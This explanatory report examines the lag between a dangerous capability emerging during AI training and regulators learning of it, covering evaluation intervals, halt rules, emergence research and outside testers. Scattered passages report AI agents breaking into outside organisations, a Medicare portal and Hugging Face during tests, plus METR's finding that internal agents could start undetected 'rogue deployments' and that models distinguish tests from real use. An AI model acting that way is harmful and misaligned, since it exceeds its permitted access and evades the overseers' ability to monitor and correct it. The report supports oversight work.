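# The lag between a dangerous AI capability appearing in training and a regulator learning of it

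## What the detection lag is, and the dates that bound it

The detection lag is the time between an AI model gaining a dangerous capability and a regulator learning of it. Such capabilities include finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. A developer may train one into a model unintentionally, and may take weeks or months to notice. A regulator here is any public body responsible for acting on this information, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The lag matters most for proposals to halt the training of a model once it becomes too capable. Training usually continues during the lag, so a halt that depends on the regulator knowing comes late by at least the length of the lag.

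### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers build these models in stages that overlap in practice. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network, to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification.

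Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete model as it stood when saved, and anyone who holds it can run, test or copy it. The developer can therefore test a model before training ends. It can also run a better test on an old checkpoint later, which is about the only way to work out afterwards when an ability appeared.

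Developers can use a model for their own work before, or without, releasing it publicly, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed that it used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of what developers already disclose publicly about internal deployment. If companies don't test a model systematically before using it internally, they will probably find problems only after something fails, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), though the paper's account is openly speculative for lack of public information.

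### Evaluations, thresholds and halt rules

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might give a model ten hours to break into a simulated company network and count the stages of the attack it completes. The count alone does not show whether the ability is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor as a gate, and the actor's own expertise, money and equipment as a ladder to which AI adds rungs. The same model may lift a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below it. The question of when a model became dangerous therefore makes sense only for a specified actor and outcome.

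A threshold writes that choice into a rule. It is the level of capability, or of a measured proxy such as the computing power used in training, at which the rule requires action. The crossing is the moment the model's actual capability passes the threshold, whether or not anyone has noticed.

Tests tend to show late that a system has crossed a danger threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled testing mathematically, estimating a system's danger as the highest level that any test has revealed. Their model assumes that a test can miss an ability that exists but cannot find one that does not, so the estimate is a lower bound and reaches the threshold no earlier than the system does. Real tests can also wrongly indicate an ability, but current ones still cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore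 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

A halt rule stops the training or use of a model when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger may be set below the threshold it protects. For example, if the threshold is the ability to take over a defended corporate network without human help, the trigger might be success at half the steps of such an attack in a simulation. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and it leads to false alarms when a model sets off the trigger without having crossed the threshold.

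Weak versions of such rules already exist, but they leave the judgement to the developer. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies", which name levels of danger at which a model is too risky to train further or to release. Bova and colleagues point out that these commitments are voluntary and that breaking them carries no explicit consequence. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model's development based on whether its risks are acceptable. METR's (2025) template for a company's framework includes risk tiers based on capability, estimates of when a model may reach the next tier, and safety margins in the evaluations.

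A voluntary pause differs from a halt rule, which sets the condition for stopping in advance and removes the choice once that condition is met. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei chose when to pause and for how long.

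The value of a late halt is disputed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models altogether, because nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a finished model is gone. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. If he is right, a halt after the crossing comes too late for its main purpose, since the dangerous checkpoint already exists. It would still have some value, because a model that stops training also stops getting more capable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping the source can prevent further damage even when earlier consequences remain.

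### The chain of dates

Five dates mark out the detection lag. The first is the crossing, and the second is the first day on which somebody runs an evaluation strong enough to show it. The time between them is the **testing lag**. It depends partly on the evaluation interval, the time or the growth in training effort between rounds of evaluations, which company frameworks set in different ways. It depends as much on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. A test run on time does not end the testing lag if elicitation is poor or if the model handles the test differently from real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish the two settings. If no adequate test ever runs, the result is a missed crossing, and the lag continues until an accident or an outsider reveals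 the ability.

The next date is the day the people responsible at the developer accept that a result means the model has passed the threshold. The wait for it is the **recognition lag**. Recognition can take time because scores need analysis, colleagues dispute them, and evidence can sit unread in a log. According to KTVU, Anthropic staff learned that Claude had broken into three outside organisations only when they reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. That incident involved no formal threshold, but a test result can go unread in the same way.

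The fourth date is the report, when the regulator receives the news. The **reporting lag** is the time between recognition and the report. The fifth date is the regulator's understanding, when its staff grasp what the report means, and it ends the detection lag. The time between report and understanding is the **assessment lag**, which can be long for mundane reasons. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Even when a report reaches the right office, someone there must be able to judge it. The US government's testing centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

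A halt rule must also account for the day the regulator's order takes effect, which falls after the detection lag ends. The **decision lag** runs from the regulator's receipt of the news to that day. It includes the assessment lag, which is also part of the detection lag, so adding the detection and decision lags counts the assessment twice. The full period a halt rule has to cover, from crossing to order, is the sum of the testing, recognition, reporting and decision lags.

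Some of these steps can be skipped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) but notes that the steps may overlap, and that automated limits or precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Bova and colleagues measure the delay between a model crossing a threshold and a test detecting it by how much AI progress occurs in that time, rather than in days. This is a better measure for a halt rule, because a model can move much further past a threshold in sixty days of rapid training than in sixty days of small adjustments. But laws use days, and the recorded cases are also measured in days.

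### Unknown and unreported capabilities

At any point in the lag, either nobody knows of the capability or the developer knows and the regulator does not. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a US early-warning system, names both problems. The "evaluation gap" is the lack of robust tests and of agreement on which capabilities are dangerous. The "reporting gap" consists of the disincentives that keep people who have found a dangerous capability from telling the government.

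An inspector with full access to the developer's documents would find an unreported capability by reading them, but would have to run a new and better test to find an unknown one. A duty to report, protection for employees who speak up, and a right of inspection therefore help with unreported capabilities and do almost nothing for unknown ones. The early-warning proposal takes the existence of evaluation techniques as given and concentrates on moving findings from "finders" through a government "coordinator" to the "defenders", the agencies that can respond. The other shortcomings it lists, in how the government uses what it receives and which agency is responsible for which risk, arise after the report, so they lengthen the assessment and decision lags.

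The recognition lag fits neither of the two situations neatly, because the evidence exists but nobody has drawn the conclusion from it. An inspector with enough time and skill might find the evidence, yet the developer can truthfully say it does not know about the capability.

Internal deployment makes both problems worse. After a public release, user reports, independent researchers and journalists can expose what the developer missed or withheld. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) observe that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators cannot reliably establish for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

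### Release dates and slow legislatures

The detection lag is different from the delay between training and release, though people often confuse them. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4, an example given in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The detection lag could have been shorter or longer than that. If OpenAI had briefed a government on the first day, the lag for everything it then knew would have nearly ended six months before release. For an ability that OpenAI had overlooked, the lag would have continued after release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes the related point that somebody can still steal or accidentally leak a model that a laboratory decides never to release.

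The two delays interact where a legal duty depends on the release date. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* promise to send the AI Office a full report on a model before they place it on the market. A later release can therefore delay the report, so extra care over the product may prolong the time during which the regulator knows nothing.

The detection lag is separate from slow lawmaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early risk ineffective or harmful measures and those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. That dilemma concerns general rules and plays out over years, whereas the detection lag concerns one model and one ability under whatever rules are in force. Passing laws faster would not make any test happen sooner, but the law does affect whether a regulator ever learns the result. No US federal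 law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out and attack other systems, as Fischer and Presta note, and the state laws that do set deadlines have narrow definitions. If the law does not require a report and the developer does not volunteer one, the reporting lag may never end.

### An invented timeline

The following example is fictitious, as are its developer, its model and all its dates. The developer runs evaluations every eight weeks during training.

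| Date (2027) | Event | Interval that ends on this date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Evaluation round; the model is below the threshold | |
| 1 March | Crossing | |
| 12 April | Next round, the first test able to show the crossing | Testing lag, 42 days |
| 26 April | Developer's recognition | Recognition lag, 14 days |
| 6 May | Report reaches the regulator | Reporting lag, 10 days |
| 27 May | Regulator's understanding | Assessment lag, 21 days |
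| 10 June | Order to halt takes effect | Decision lag, 35 days, counted from 6 May |

The detection lag is 87 days, from 1 March to 27 May. The halt comes 101 days after the crossing.

Suppose a testing rule halves the evaluation interval to four weeks. A round then falls on 15 March, which cuts the testing lag from 42 days to 14. Every later date comes 28 days earlier, so the detection lag falls from 87 days to 59. The gain depends on when the crossing happens. If it had happened on 20 March, the next round would have been on 12 April under either schedule, and the stricter rule would have made no difference. More frequent rounds also don't help if the tests are too weak. If the 12 April round misses the capability because of inadequate elicitation and the next one, on 7 June, catches it, the original lag of 87 days grows to 143.

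A rule that developers must report within three days of recognising a crossing cuts the reporting lag from ten days to three, and the detection lag from 87 days to 80. Even an instant report would save only ten days, because 56 days pass before the developer has anything to report. The deadline also gives a reluctant developer a reason to delay recognising a crossing. A rule that requires the raw test results within three days of the test avoids this. The regulator would then have the results on 15 April, three weeks sooner than in the table, but would have to analyse them itself.

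Neither kind of rule shortens the decision lag. It would shorten if a rule required the developer to stop training on the day it recognized the capability, without waiting for an order. Training would then end on 26 April instead of 10 June, which is 56 days past the threshold instead of 101, so the safety margin would have 45 fewer days of growth to cover. The detection lag would stay at 87 days, because the regulator would still learn of the capability on 27 May.

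## Whether a capability has a date of emergence

The detection lag starts at the crossing, so measuring the lag requires dating the crossing. Whether a developer can do this afterwards depends on what counts as having a capability and on whether capabilities grow gradually or appear within a short stretch of training.

### Three candidate dates

In the loosest sense, a model has a capability once its weights contain what the task requires, even if nobody knows how to elicit it. Under a stricter definition, it has the capability only once an expert could elicit it with the best methods available at the time. Under the strictest, it has the capability only once an ordinary user could ask in plain words and usually get a correct result.

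Step-by-step reasoning shows that years can pass between a capability entering a model's weights, experts drawing it out and ordinary users getting it. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, or weights. Two years later, researchers found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3's largest size as the scale at which this instruction starts to help. So the ability had probably been in the weights since 2020, leaving aside OpenAI's further training of the model in between, and experts could draw it out from 2022. Ordinary users got it in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning unprompted. But o1 was a new model, so ordinary users arguably never got the ability from GPT-3 itself.

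Even the date an expert gives for a capability's emergence depends on the standard used. Wei and colleagues count any improvement over ordinary prompting as enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links productive use of such reasoning to GPT-4, a later model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

For a halt rule, the crossing is best understood as the first date on which an expert with a stated budget of time, tools and computing power could have elicited the capability. A latent capability can be observed only by eliciting it, and waiting until ordinary users could elicit it would ignore skilled attackers and thieves. Tests of old checkpoints can bracket the date. If a developer's best current method elicits the capability from the 1 March checkpoint but not from the 22 February one, the estimated crossing falls in the week between. A better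 method may later succeed on the February checkpoint too, so the estimated lag is a minimum. Heavy further training is an exception, because it can teach an old checkpoint a new capability and make the estimated date too early.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

This method assumes that a capability is absent on one date and present on another. The best-known version of this view comes from Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and multiplications, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The score of Google's LaMDA model didn't jump until 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. These comparisons use separate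 finished models, so they don't show how an ability changes from week to week while one model trains.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" concluded that nobody could predict abilities that appear only in larger models by extrapolating from smaller ones. It also gave an example of a failed test being explained too early. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed. The size a model needs also varies. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, possibly because of better data. The amount of computation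 at which one model gained an ability is therefore a poor guide to how much the next model will need.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) objected that many of the jumps came from how results were scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that discontinuous measures produce apparent emergence and that continuous ones show smooth, predictable change.

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success on each step is independent of the others. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Improving per-step accuracy by less than a fifth therefore raises the success rate on the whole task more than fivefold.

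| Success rate per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Testers who count only completed tasks see almost nothing at first and then a steep climb, while those who give partial credit see steady progress throughout. Both methods measure something real. An intruder who needs all ten steps of an attack to succeed gains little from a single attempt that gets eight right, so the harm can arrive quickly even though the skill grows slowly. But the intruder can try again. With an 80% chance of success at each step, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one complete success. If failed attempts have no consequences for the intruder, the danger begins well before the whole-task score looks alarming.

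Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this argument, writing that exact-match scoring can make small compounding gains look like emergence. On six tasks, they found that smaller models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. However, they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no sequence of steps over which gains could compound, and they could not use the gradual improvement in predictions to tell at what model size a score would jump.

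*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring objection on checkpoints saved during training, rescoring two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. Scoring therefore explains some jumps, but probably not all.

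Some of the disagreement comes from the word "emergence." *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers use it both for sudden jumps in a score and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Untrained abilities are hard to detect even when they grow smoothly, because a developer is unlikely to have a test ready for an ability it did not aim to produce.

### Inside a single training run

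A halt rule deals with one model during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this case in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with checkpoints from throughout training, and compared ten models with different random starting weights at each of five sizes. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence that had begun to repeat, and they looked for the first checkpoint that gave the right answer. Some of the smaller models learned this early, some late, and some never. At the two largest sizes all ten learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

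The scoring objection does not explain this result, because the jump appears in a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That probability stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. A skill like this has a date of emergence, and the developer can place it to within 1% of the run.

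But the date can still depend on how the capability is elicited. The jump coincided with changes in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. When the team copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the one just before it, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. The experiment does not settle whether the skill was latent in the earlier checkpoint, because most of what it needed was already there, or absent, because the missing part came from a later model. It also used models of at most 410 million parameters and tasks much simpler than breaking into a network.

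The average date when a simple skill emerges may be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. A formula using batch size (how many pieces of text go into each training update) and context size (how long each piece is) accounted for about 97% of the variation in the number of updates before the mechanism appeared. Its fitted values imply that doubling the batch size cuts that number by about 28%, and doubling the context size by about a third. This works because the researchers knew exactly which mechanism to look for, which is much less clear for hacking or weapons advice.

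Inspecting a model's internals could give earlier warning than testing its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says that the mechanisms behind an ability may develop gradually even when the ability appears suddenly. It also warns that behavioural tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

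Evidence from much larger models comes mainly from the companies that train them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text, in support of common limits on development. The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability with which the model predicted it, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

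| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| One recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | A burst of solved mathematics problems |
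| Range still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki holds that prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. On that view, log-perplexity tracks the intelligence latent in the weights, and the other techniques determine when an expert or an ordinary user can access it.

The mathematics episode is his main example of a sudden arrival. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After it moved to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single message thread, according to Free Press Journal.

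In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, which may or may not come from the same model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an outside analysis, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372, including full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Of the 372, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Even after a release like this, a threshold such as "can solve open problems in mathematics" would have no clear crossing date unless it named the problems and the share a model must solve.

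Anthropic also reported a major result in this period. On 20 November one of its mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians checked it by computer the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. As Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, no figures from other laboratories are available, so it is unknown whether Anthropic's progress came at a similar log-perplexity to OpenAI's.

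Pachocki also said that OpenAI does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for them. If one of them is dangerous and no test covers it, OpenAI will miss the crossing.

According to Hindustan Times, the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI's newer models predict that code better than its older ones did, but they do not show that reaching 0.8 or 0.76 produced any particular ability. OpenAI matched levels to abilities afterwards, from a small number of models, and chose which abilities to list. Pachocki said that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the company's private code.

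The series also misses much of what makes models more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses that reasoning raises capability a great deal without lowering perplexity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two other models with matching perplexity but very different abilities. In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), the loss of eight Pythia models of increasing size falls along a single smooth curve, with no sign of the shift in behaviour that the preprint claims to find by other means.

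Even the shape of OpenAI's curve is uncertain. The company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter a per-token average even if a model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

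### What each kind of growth implies for a halt rule

If a capability grows smoothly, its exact date of emergence matters little. A developer can give partial credit, track the score across checkpoints, and stop training at a trigger set below the threshold. In the ten-step example, the developer could stop once the model gets 85% of steps right, when it still fails the whole task four times in five. This works only if the testers have picked the right steps, because a model that finds a different route to the same harm might never set off the trigger.

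If the capability arrives suddenly, a trigger based on the same skill gives no warning, because the model can go from almost no ability to nearly full ability between two checkpoints. The safety margin then has to be based on a measure that changes more smoothly, such as training computation or log-perplexity, but OpenAI's series shows that post-training can add a great deal of ability without changing log-perplexity. Dates from earlier training runs are only a rough guide. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, the date varied between models of the same size, and larger models learned sooner on average, so a date from a smaller model would tend to be too late for a larger one. Testing more often would shorten the lag after a sudden crossing but would not prevent the crossing.

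A dangerous task may well involve both smooth and sudden growth, because it can be a long chain of steps, some of which a model learns abruptly. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which steps those are, so it is safer to design a halt rule for sudden growth. If growth turns out to be smooth, the rule will have stopped training earlier than necessary. A rule designed for smooth growth may not stop training until the model already has the capability, which is a worse error.

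## How often models are tested during training and internal use

How often a developer evaluates its models limits how short it can reliably make the detection lag, however quickly it reports the results. Companies have set the interval between evaluations by months elapsed, by growth in training effort, and by release dates, and each choice leaves different periods of a model's life uncovered.

### The delay a test schedule adds

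If a developer tests a model every T days, and the model is equally likely to cross a capability threshold on any day between two rounds of testing, the next round starts on average T/2 days after the crossing, and at most T days after it. If the tests take d days to run and analyse, the result arrives on average T/2 + d days after the crossing, and at most T + d days after it.

The table uses 28 days for d, which is 20 business days.

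| Interval between rounds | Average wait for the next round | Average time to a result | Longest time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 91 days | 119 days | 210 days |
| 91 days | 45.5 days | 73.5 days | 119 days |
| 28 days | 14 days | 42 days | 56 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 31.5 days | 35 days |

Moving from half-yearly to monthly rounds shortens the average delay by 77 days, but moving from monthly to weekly rounds shortens it by only another 10.5. With monthly rounds, most of the delay already comes from the tests themselves, and a developer that started a four-week test every week would have four under way at once. Quick automated tests avoid this problem, though they may miss more.

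### What starts a new round

Calendar time is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, so several companies turned to effective compute, the number of operations used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles the operations and finds algorithms that need half as many for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with numerical triggers, and all three later changed or dropped them.

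| Company | Earlier trigger | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months (2023); the three months became six in 2024 | Risk Reports every three to six months (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | A planned release of a frontier model, a much more capable agent even if only for internal use, or an unexpected jump in an updated model (April 2025) |
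| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | "Regular" tests of its most powerful models, plus tests of any model that shows an exceptional increase in capability (2025) |
| Meta | No numerical trigger | Assessment during development and before release, with no fixed interval (2025) |

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter schedule had made its teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods. A rushed evaluation can miss that a model has crossed a danger threshold when a careful one would catch it. Google DeepMind dealt with the gap between rounds by setting an alert level meant to be triggered before a model could reach the danger level untested.

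A compute trigger also spaces testing rounds unevenly in time. Suppose a 100-day run uses chips at a constant rate and ends with ten times the effective compute of the last model tested. A twofold trigger starts rounds on days 20, 40 and 80, a fourfold trigger only on day 40, and a sixfold trigger only on day 60. The gaps lengthen because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If capability rises by the same amount with each doubling, models tend to cross capability thresholds early in each gap, and the average wait for the next round under a fourfold trigger is about 61% of the gap instead of half.

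Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to running lighter evaluations at "appropriate trigger points", which they define themselves by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or similar measures. They must also send the AI Office a report before releasing a model and update that report afterwards, generally at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They must have an evaluation schedule and justify it, but the Code sets no maximum interval between evaluations during training.

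A jump in scores is the weakest of the triggers in use, because somebody has to run a test to notice it. Automated tests that use little compute can check for jumps continuously, but only in the skills they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already listed. A company that waits for a jump on its existing tests would miss one in a skill those tests don't cover.

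Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 18% overall, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, one of four groups of criteria. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion in that group would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any group. Much of the problem was wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has missed a test. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. They also measure written commitments, and a company might test more often than its framework requires.

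### Internal use before release

When only a release triggers testing, a company can use a model internally for months without having to test it. OpenAI's 2025 rule also covers some internal agents, but OpenAI decides which ones are capable enough to be included.

The best-documented length of an internal-only period comes from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three models in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. All three were still unreleased on 5 November, when METR published its findings about them. The oldest had finished training 97 to 127 days earlier, depending on the exact date in July. Staff may have begun using it before or after its training ended.

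Anthropic did test these models, since METR worked from their benchmark scores. But benchmark scores are not a judgement that a model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic publishes such judgements in its periodic Risk Reports and in the system cards for new models. METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. On a purely periodic schedule, a model finished on 16 July would have to wait for the next report or its own release to get a published judgement.

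Models in this uncovered period can already cause harm. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an assessment covering February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. METR published the assessment on 19 May, according to the dated list in its *Featured Research*, so even this close outside look at internal models reached the public at least seven weeks after the period it covered.

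Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that outsiders should test models during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes his view that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. The article appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. The break-in supports Hobbhahn's point about timing, but it also means that earlier tests create an earlier risk of harm unless the developer can contain the model during testing.

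### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually get access shortly before release. Some told Axios that their time with a model had shrunk from weeks to days. They often share a single connection with other testers, under a usage cap, so they may not have time to finish a larger test.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers' access ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. This reduces missed threshold crossings, and it can also reduce false alarms because testers can check a surprising result before reporting it. The EU Code requires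 "appropriate" access and time for outside testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice.

Longer access requires the developer's staff to supervise the visitors and set up safeguards against leaks, and it may delay the release. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI. A four-week wait would use up almost a third of a three-month lead.

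A developer could give outside testers 20 business days without delaying release if it let them start as soon as its own staff began using the model. The oldest of Anthropic's three unreleased models had been inside the company for at least 97 days, more than three times as long as those four weeks. The developer would still have to pay for supervision and accept the security risk, and the testers would have to repeat some work if the model changed before release.

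Cost can also limit testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short testing windows and limited access to the fact that companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

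### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with standing access to its systems, much as some bank supervisors keep permanent staff at the largest banks. Anthropic made that comparison when it gave METR such access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In principle, embedded evaluators can examine a new checkpoint or a strange result when it appears, without waiting for the next scheduled visit.

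Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced an arrangement with METR. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content.

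Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at an intermediate level get more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions.

METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. A review with only this access can find weak arguments but is unlikely to find an unknown capability. In May, for instance, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff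 survey that offered little evidence.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies leaves two weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts cited by CNA regard as a threat to independence. The evaluators are also not regulators, so a government learns of METR's findings when METR publishes them, unless somebody briefs it sooner. Standing access can therefore shorten the testing and recognition lags without shortening the reporting lag. On 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring both embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and testing by government agencies or organisations they license, WPXI reported. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

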